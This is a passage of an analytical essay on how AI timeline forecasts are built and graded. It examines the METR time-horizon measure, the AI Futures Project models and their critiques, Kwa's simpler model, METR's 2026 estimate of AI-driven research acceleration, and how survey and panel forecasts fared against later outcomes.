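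AI Impacts also asked a question whose answers can be extrapolated into a forecast: how much of the way to human-level performance had respondents' own areas covered since they joined them? At a constant pace, an area that covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another twenty to cover the rest. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a median projection of 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years that respondents gave directly for all tasks than to the 93 years they gave for all occupations, so it slightly supports the earlier date. But the projection leaves out any acceleration, each respondent judged only one area, and respondents had to decide how far away human level is before they could estimate the fraction already covered.

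Can averaging supply the justification that the individual answers lack? It can help if people's errors are independent, because errors in opposite directions then cancel. Suppose every answer contains a shared error of $b$ years and a separate random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ years. The expected squared error of the average of $n$ answers is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With $\sigma=40$ and 857 respondents, which is half of those asked about tasks, the random errors leave an uncertainty of only about 1.4 years. Adding respondents doesn't reduce the shared error. The form of the question alone moved the even-odds date by 17 years, so if both groups held the same beliefs on average, at least one of the two dates is off from those beliefs by more than eight years. Researchers also read the same papers and react to the same products, and the 13-year shift after ChatGPT suggests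 that many of them revised their dates together.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in the *FAQ* that there seems "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable", and that people should treat them as rough estimates. She defends asking anyway, because policymakers have to bet on some view of the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few. The surveys have also refuted the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction. Both points seem right, and neither requires the medians to be accurate. The 2023 survey measured opinion carefully, but as evidence about when AI will arrive, it is about as good as the typical respondent's reasons, which it did not collect.

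The Forecasting Research Institute collects panelists' reasons for their forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three surveys panelists spent a median of 44 minutes on each and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in all. Readers can check those arguments against events, much as John Crox checked Cotra's inputs. They can't check the published median this way, because two panelists may give the same year for incompatible reasons.

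## The AI Futures Project's models, 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, publishes the code and inputs behind its forecasts, so others can check how a date was calculated as well as the reasons for it. The group starts from tests of what AI can already do, whereas Cotra started from the computing power of the brain. It relies most on the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

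### METR's time horizon

METR gives AI systems a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that people have also completed. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long it took a skilled person. For each system, METR fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate. That length is the system's time horizon. An AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds, on average, at 80% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, though the AI may need only three minutes to do them.

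Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) report in *Timelines Forecast* that METR found the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. From 2024 onward it had doubled every 3.5 months, though that figure came from only a few systems.

The measured horizon depends heavily on the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's set, the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies. Kokotajlo also points out that the people whose completion times set the lengths of the longer tasks tended to be more skilled, and that the curve-fitting can occasionally give a system a shorter horizon because the system improved at some of the tasks.

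### The model behind *AI 2027*

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic published their timelines model in April 2025 alongside the scenario *AI 2027*, but the scenario's dates did not come from the model. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication, his median had moved later, though everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. Changing the scenario to 2028 would have been a lot of work, so the model served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

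Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power. The forecast assumes no large catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply-chain disruption.

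Their simpler method extends the time-horizon trend. In March 2025 the best 80% horizon was 15 minutes, and they estimated it was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of working time. Lifland's estimate was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work.

If every doubling takes the same time $T_0$, then $n$ doublings take $nT_0$. Lifland and Jurkovic also considered a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, $n$ doublings take

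$$T_0\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots+0.9^{\,n-1})=10\,T_0\,(1-0.9^{\,n}).$$

The table applies both formulas to their median estimates, counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

| | Jurkovic | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon required | 1.5 months | 10 years |
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 10 | 16 |
| Time at a steady 4.5 months per doubling | 45 months (late 2028) | 73 months (spring 2031) |
| Time if each doubling is 10% quicker | 29 months (summer 2027) | 37 months (spring 2028) |

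Making the system fast and cheap enough adds about four months, and companies' unreleased models are about a month ahead of their public ones. The forecasting model also accounts for AI speeding up its own development in the meantime, which brings every date forward. Lifland gave the steady and accelerating curves a 45% chance each, and Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%. Both gave slowing doublings a 10% chance.

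The more complex method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that people and machines can both attempt. The forecasters estimate when AI will match the best humans on it, then add the time needed to cross seven gaps between those tasks and real work at an AI company. Lifland's median estimates include 18 months to reach month-long tasks, 6 months to work without ready-made tests and 5.5 months for unknown problems. Lifland's seven gaps total about 42 months of progress at the 2024 pace, compared with 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. Lifland and Jurkovic had some guidance from METR's data on the time horizon and from price trends on cost, but they admit that they estimated the other gaps much less rigorously.

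The trend method gave a median of 2027 for both Lifland and Jurkovic. The gaps method gave 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After adjusting for factors outside the models, they gave medians of 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively.

### titotal's critique

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the model and its code. The most damaging criticism concerned the accelerating curve. Since $0.9^n$ shrinks towards zero, the time required can never exceed $10\,T_0$, or 45 months, when the horizon becomes infinite. The curve therefore meets any requirement, however long, by the end of 2028. Raising Lifland's requirement from 10 years to 1,200 years delays the date by only about four months.

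The curve is nearly as insensitive to the starting point. If AI's horizon in 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would have needed 36 more doublings to meet Jurkovic's requirement, but on this curve it would have met it only about 15 months later. When another reader ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still in 2026, and the median moved only to 2035. Because the forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is today, measurements of current capability give it little support.

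Lifland and Jurkovic expected acceleration mainly because doublings had become faster since 2024 and because someone who can do a one-month project seems to need few extra skills to do a two-month one. titotal replied that the recent speed-up could be temporary or could reflect a faster but steady trend, and that AI has far fewer long projects to learn from than short ones. The model also used the 10% figure as if it were known exactly. To show how little the data constrain the shape of the curve, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

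titotal also found that a widely shared graph of the model's supposed prediction did not come from the model. Its caption said each doubling was 15% easier, while the simulations used 10%, and it put one system's horizon at 30 minutes instead of 15. Supporters were comparing new AI systems with this curve and counting a good match as evidence for the forecast. Lifland plotted some real simulations and agreed that the graph didn't represent them. In the gaps method, the write-up fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland said the fit had informed those choices.

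The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to correct several of them. It disputed titotal's overall verdict, arguing that a superhuman coder by 2027 was still a serious possibility and that nobody had a better model. Lifland and Kokotajlo first wrote that the criticisms would not move their overall median significantly, then changed this to say they plausibly would. An update Lifland had already prepared treats the acceleration as uncertain and gives medians of 2029 for the trend method and 2030 for the gaps method.

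I think titotal was right about the model and the authors were right that this didn't settle the date.

 A poorly supported curve is weak evidence for 2027, but showing that it is poorly supported gives no evidence for a later year.

Another error was found later. The model was supposed to increase AI's effect on the pace of research gradually as the superhuman coder approached, but the code increased it too quickly. In the forecasters' example, halfway between a 1.1-fold and an 8.5-fold speed-up should have been 1.87-fold, but the code gave 3.06-fold. This error alone had made the median about nine months too early.

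### The model of December 2025

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive. This is a system that can take over all of an AI company's coding, to the point that the company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Unlike the superhuman coder, an Automated Coder does not have to be 30 times as fast.

Each simulation starts with projections of the leading company's computing power and staff. Research makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute. The time horizon rises with effective compute, so the time horizon assumed necessary for an Automated Coder determines how much effective compute it requires. As in Davidson's model, AI speeds up its own development, here by gradually taking over the coding.

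The new model also includes two limits on this feedback. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, which the 2025 model had left out, and software improvements get harder to find, which it had not properly accounted for.

After the Automated Coder milestone, the model tracks AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. When AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher, the system is a Superhuman AI Researcher and the company no longer needs human researchers. The model then estimates, much more roughly, when AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

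With median inputs, the accelerating version of the old trend model gave January 2027 as the arrival date of a superhuman coder, while the new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years' difference to a smaller estimated effect of AI on research before full automation. It attributes about one year each to revised input estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for experiments. Most of the shift therefore came from rebuilding the model, with little from new observations of AI.

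The measured inputs include METR's time horizons and past growth in computing power. The horizon required for an Automated Coder and how much easier each doubling gets are judgements. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. With steady doublings and his other inputs unchanged, his date moved five years later, to 2034. Some inputs combine measurement and judgement. For research taste, the authors looked at how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on other measures, then assumed that taste would behave similarly.

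### From simulations to percentiles

The AI Futures Project produces a probability distribution by giving each uncertain input a range and running the model many times, drawing a new value for every input each time. If 1,000 simulations are sorted by date, the 100th gives the 10th percentile and the 500th gives the median. The spread reflects the forecasters' uncertainty about the inputs, assuming that the equations are right.

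With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved the median to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile to 2085, and put the 10th at mid-2027. His main reasons were unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the earlier model and was glad he had. These are sensible reasons for later dates, but no calculation shows that the 90th percentile should be 2085 rather than 2075 or 2100.

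Lifland's forecast has a very long upper tail. His 10th percentile is 1.5 years after the end of 2025, and his median is 6.5 years after it. A log-normal curve through those two points would have its 90th percentile in 2054, three decades earlier than his. Simulations end up in the tail when the required horizon is long, when doublings get harder, or when growth in computing power and staff slows before AI reaches that horizon. Lifland's adjustment also allows for unnoticed errors in the model.

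His final 10% covers both arrival after 2085 and no arrival at all, and he doesn't say how it is split between them. The model can't be used to estimate the split, because its default automation curve levels off at 105% of coding tasks, which guarantees that AI can do all of them at some level of capability. Full automation is therefore possible by assumption, though a simulation can take extremely long to reach it. Kokotajlo writes that people should use such a model only after asking whether AGI is possible at all, a question he considered already answered. He left a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050, which also combines late arrival with no arrival.

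### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa built a simpler model with eight, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa was particularly worried about the parameter in the larger model that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder. Changing it could move that model's predicted date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

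Kwa's model does without time horizons. The share $f$ of AI research tasks that AI can do depends directly on effective compute $E$:

$$f=\frac{1}{1+(E_{1/2}/E)^{v}},$$

where $E_{1/2}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly the share rises. People do only the remaining tasks, so their labour goes $1/(1-f)$ times as far. At 50% automation it counts double, and at 99% it counts a hundredfold. The extra labour improves software, which raises $E$ and automates more tasks.

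Going from 50% to 99% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of $99^{1/v}$. Kwa put $1/v$ between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor is between about a thousand and 240 million. At the model's early-2026 pace of 13-fold growth a year, that would take under three years at the low end and seven and a half at the high end. The full model also includes faster research, diminishing returns and an eventual slowdown in the growth of computing power, and its median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

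Kwa's result gives the larger model some support, because he reached a similar period without that model's most troublesome parameter and with cautious assumptions, such as automation that approaches 100% but never reaches it. But he based his model on the AI Futures Model and took his inputs from "educated guesses" in other models and from asking around, so some agreement was to be expected. The targets also differ, since automating 99% of research tasks takes more than automating all coding.

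Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The first exception is a large one, because many people who forecast later dates expect progress to stall. He also thought testing the model on past data was probably not feasible, because AI had automated very little AI research before 2025.

### Revisions in the first eight months of 2026

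The AI Futures Project first revised its dates in the spring of 2026, when its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had improved its measurements, and new systems had continued the fast trend seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5.

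Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Revising the requirement in response to a new system is reasonable, but it makes the forecasting model harder to test, because the same good result can both raise the measured horizon and lower the required one.

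By August the AI Futures Project was less satisfied with time horizons. It admitted that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

The simple version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as productive, that the gain (the productivity multiplier minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of spring 2028.

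The present uplift was hard to estimate. An experiment by METR had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 times, probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of about 4 times. With the other two numbers unchanged, raising the uplift from 1.04 to 4 moves the date from spring 2030 to autumn 2027.

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The authors had tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

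### An outcome with a probability below 4%

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

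The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the August version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7-fold in November.

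This would also have been surprising under Kwa's model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the overall pace requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Researchers improve only software, while effective compute also depends on hardware, so software progress would have to be two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so if labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold because the faster pace gets harder to sustain as researchers use up the easier ideas.

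In Kwa's model, a tenfold gain in labour corresponds to 90% automation. Going from 50%, the top of Kwa's range for January 2026, to 90% would take at least a 27-fold increase in effective compute. At the model's starting pace, effective compute grows about 8-fold in ten months.

### How close this comes to a refutation

An outcome with a 4% probability does not contradict a model, since the threshold suggested earlier for treating an outcome as ruled out was 1%. Forecasters who publish dozens of predictions should also expect a few outcomes this unlikely. But the pace of AI-assisted research is central to this model because it determines how soon the later milestones arrive. If a rival model had given the same outcome a 40% chance, the odds favoring it over the AI Futures Model would have risen tenfold.

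That assumes the speed-up really was at least 1.7-fold. As an invented example, suppose METR would report such a figure 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when the real speed-up is smaller. A model that gives the large speed-up itself a 4% chance then gives METR's report of it a 22% chance, and the rival gives the report a 44% chance. The rival's advantage falls from 10:1 to about 2:1. How badly the model failed therefore depends on how reliable METR's estimate is.

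Outsiders can judge this only in part, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they relied on redacted material. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, says the removed material included the reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the continuing acceleration.

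The 1.7 depends on both the benchmark trend, which is public, and the 80%, which readers cannot check. If the trend for all developers, 1.4, were a better guide to Anthropic's real pace, the same arithmetic would give an AI speed-up of only 1.3-fold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at publicly released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The faster trend becomes clear when Anthropic's internal models are included. METR's conclusion did not surprise Mowshowitz, because the companies had been saying much the same thing.

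If METR is right, the December 2025 rebuild made one of the model's most important parts worse. The largest single correction reduced the model's estimate of how much AI speeds up research before full automation. In *AI 2027*, AI was already speeding up software progress 1.5-fold in early 2026, and Lifland and colleagues now put the real acceleration five months ahead of that scenario. The earlier model had a coding error and ignored diminishing returns, so if its higher figures were more accurate, that was partly luck. Correcting those mistakes would not necessarily improve the forecast if other mistakes had been cancelling them out.

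### What the authors changed

In August, Kokotajlo had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the authors forecast that it would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They called METR's report the biggest reason for the change.

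The AI Futures Project did not yet have a corrected model, so as a stopgap it kept the old one and discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Requiring the simulations to also show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made the dates later, because it implied that the speed-up was growing more slowly. The project compared these results with several simple extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

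Filtering is a standard way to learn from an observation, but here it would leave fewer than 40 of every 1,000 simulations, even with Kokotajlo's inputs. It also assumes that the remaining simulations matched the observation for the right reasons. If the speed-up came from something the model leaves out, such as a one-time improvement in training, those simulations would still reproduce it through automation and project it forward. The authors examined possible causes of the error in both the inputs and the structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

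The simple extrapolations are not independent of METR's report or of each other. One continues the recent pace of progress, another uses Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, and a third uses Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated. A mistake in how one company measures itself could affect them all.

Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR would have to give up on time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks are so expensive to build and to time people on. METR's next update, on 20 November, gives some reason to doubt that forecast, because it includes much longer tasks than the original set, as well as some that depend on judgement. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested public models, and its full title adds that their capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

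The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test takes something close to the research taste that a Superhuman AI Researcher needs, so this result is evidence against one arriving soon. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's unreleased models, which may be better, and a skill missing in November 2026 could still appear within a year.

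The new forecast should be much easier to test than Lifland's 2025 distribution, which put a 10% probability on dates after 2085. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher and without a deliberate slowdown, the forecasters will have been wrong about the outcome they considered likely. But in the same post they call for companies to pause or slow frontier development, and if companies did, the forecast's condition of no deliberate slowdown would not be met.

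## What grading the short-term predictions shows

To get evidence about their long-term forecasts before human-level AI arrives, forecasters often add dated, measurable predictions, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue at the end of next year. Anyone can grade these within months. Forecasters hope that people who predict the next year well will also be better at predicting the next twenty, which is true only if the same causes drive events over both periods.

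In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared what their own scenario, *AI 2027*, described for 2025 with what happened.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

They gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means that real progress matches the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, which is a pace of about 0.2 assuming linear progress.

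Other predictions did better. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, though its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. Computing power grew mostly on schedule, except perhaps in the largest single training run. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace if the prediction is a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the predicted pace if it is the mistaken graph that titotal had criticised.

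Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at roughly 65%. They grouped the predictions into categories and combined the category results, which gave 58% to 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project prefers the lower figures, which make the scenario look worse. Its reason is sound, since seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power and the project is mainly uncertain about what a given amount of computing power can achieve.

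The weighting also changes the projected dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would happen from spring 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the 65% range to mid-2028 through mid-2030. They used the AI Futures Model for this adjustment, so the result isn't independent of that model.

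A reviewer at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the overall figure gave too little weight to the most important item, how much AI speeds up its own development. The pace for that item was only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the 17% was so low because he and Lifland had since reduced their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began.

Suppose a scenario starts with AI speeding up research by 20% and predicts 40% a year later. If the true figures are 3% and 23%, the speed-up has grown by the predicted 20 points. But it is only 3 points above the scenario's starting value, out of a predicted 20, so its pace is 0.15. Kokotajlo's reply is therefore reasonable, although the scenario was still wrong about the level. By November, Lifland and colleagues put this item, once the furthest behind, ahead of the scenario.

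In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. New data contributed to the rise, but the August grading also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, so the February and August figures don't measure quite the same thing. The largest error in August was in a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI. The group wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure. That may be right, but replacing measures after their predictions miss would make the grade less informative.

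Most of the scenario's verbal predictions for 2025 were on schedule, according to its authors. As predicted, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, and the agents struggled to find widespread use. Some predictions were easy. The authors admit that a passage on how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when they published it. The scenario also predicted that the leading company would be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead looked more like 0 to 2 months. It predicted that China's government would be merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but by August there was no sign of that.

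### Why a scenario is hard to grade

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say that their goal is predictive accuracy, but *AI 2027* describes one course of events and gives no probabilities for its details. The scenario follows the year they thought most likely, 2027, and their medians were somewhat later. Those later medians imply that reality will run behind the scenario more often than not, so a pace below 1 doesn't count against their probabilities.

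Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the scenario had one in March 2027. March 2027 is 23 months after the scenario's publication and mid-2030 is 63 months after it, so his median corresponds to about 37% of the scenario's pace. By that rough measure, 65% was faster than he expected. But the scenario doesn't show whether he expected a steady pace. If he expected the first two years to go as written and the delay to come later, 65% was slower than he expected.

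Grading the whole forecast as a single yes-or-no prediction would be no better, because if 15 details are independent and each has an 80% chance of being right, there is only a 3.5% chance that all of them are. A proper scoring rule requires a probability for each detail, such as an 80% chance that the SWE-bench score will fall within a stated range. Without these probabilities, graders can measure how far off a prediction was, but not how unlikely the forecaster thought that result was.

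A reader of Second Thoughts raised another problem. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will continue fairly normally until early 2027 and that AI will then suddenly take over most office work. Accuracy on the first prediction doesn't show that the second will come true.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The AI Digest, an online publication, did ask for ranges when it surveyed 421 people about AI's progress by the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through posts on X and its newsletter. Epoch AI reviewed the results. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040.

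The table gives the median forecast and the result for each numerical question. About a third of respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
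| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

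The ranges contained the answer about 77% of the time on average, close to the intended 80%. This is encouraging, but it rests on only seven outcomes, and the almost fivefold growth in revenue surprised a large share of the respondents at once. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had made the same errors as the group did on SWE-bench and revenue, with forecasts that were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

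The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. Some people answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and others afterwards. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3's reported 24% had already beaten the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025. The later group overreacted and forecast too high, so the earlier group's low forecasts and the later group's high ones cancelled out in the combined median. Also, OpenAI reported the starting score itself, while Epoch AI measured the final one, and Epoch AI's tests had given o3 less than 19%.

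The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in four areas. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list, so that question had no answer, and raised the level in the other three. The median forecasts of an increase had been 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill.

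### Early and late timelines score about the same

Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the five benchmarks, the early group had a mean score of −0.014 and the late group had a mean of +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good at forecasting, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 39% of the time.

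The 2025 scores therefore give almost no reason to prefer either group's timeline. The comparison was a weak test because nearly everyone in the survey expected human-level AI by 2040, so it mostly compared people who expected it around 2030 with people who expected it later in the 2030s. A forecaster with a median of 2080 might have scored better or much worse.

Even a larger survey might not show which group is more accurate. The early group tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but people can have late timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of general ability. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree substantially about what a high score means. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects AGI to take several decades. When two forecasters give a test result the same probability, the result isn't evidence for either one's timeline,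 however far apart their dates are.

### Panels that expected slower progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) was further off. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the panel's median expert expected AI to score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Todd reports actual scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

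The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, failed even sooner. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected AI to score 14% on the benchmark's hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. The forecast was too low on either figure, but a jump of a few problems is weak evidence of how much AI improved.

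In a comparison of such records published in October 2026, Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. Some of the forecasts graded are Todd's own. As a member of the LEAP panel, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but AI passed that score a year early. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the stated ranges, and the other two were much too slow. Todd also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Admitting errors makes the account more credible, but Todd chose which forecasts to compare and had previously argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the comparison is useful mainly as a guide to the underlying data rather than for its overall verdict.

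The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk had 169 participants and covered a broader set of questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to the results AI later achieved on three language-model benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

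| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level Olympiad result by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. But they all depended on how quickly language models improved, so someone who misjudged that would probably have missed all four. If they count as a single surprise of average size, the ratio is less than 3 to 1. The right figure is somewhere in between, but the table doesn't contain enough information to determine it.

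Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, which made their forecasts there less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. The experts' greater accuracy on AI could therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology that happened to suit those questions.

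Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well. The participants' median forecast was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend. Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risks, so selecting the best short-term forecasters would not have produced distinctly different estimates for the century.

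### The famous mathematics problem

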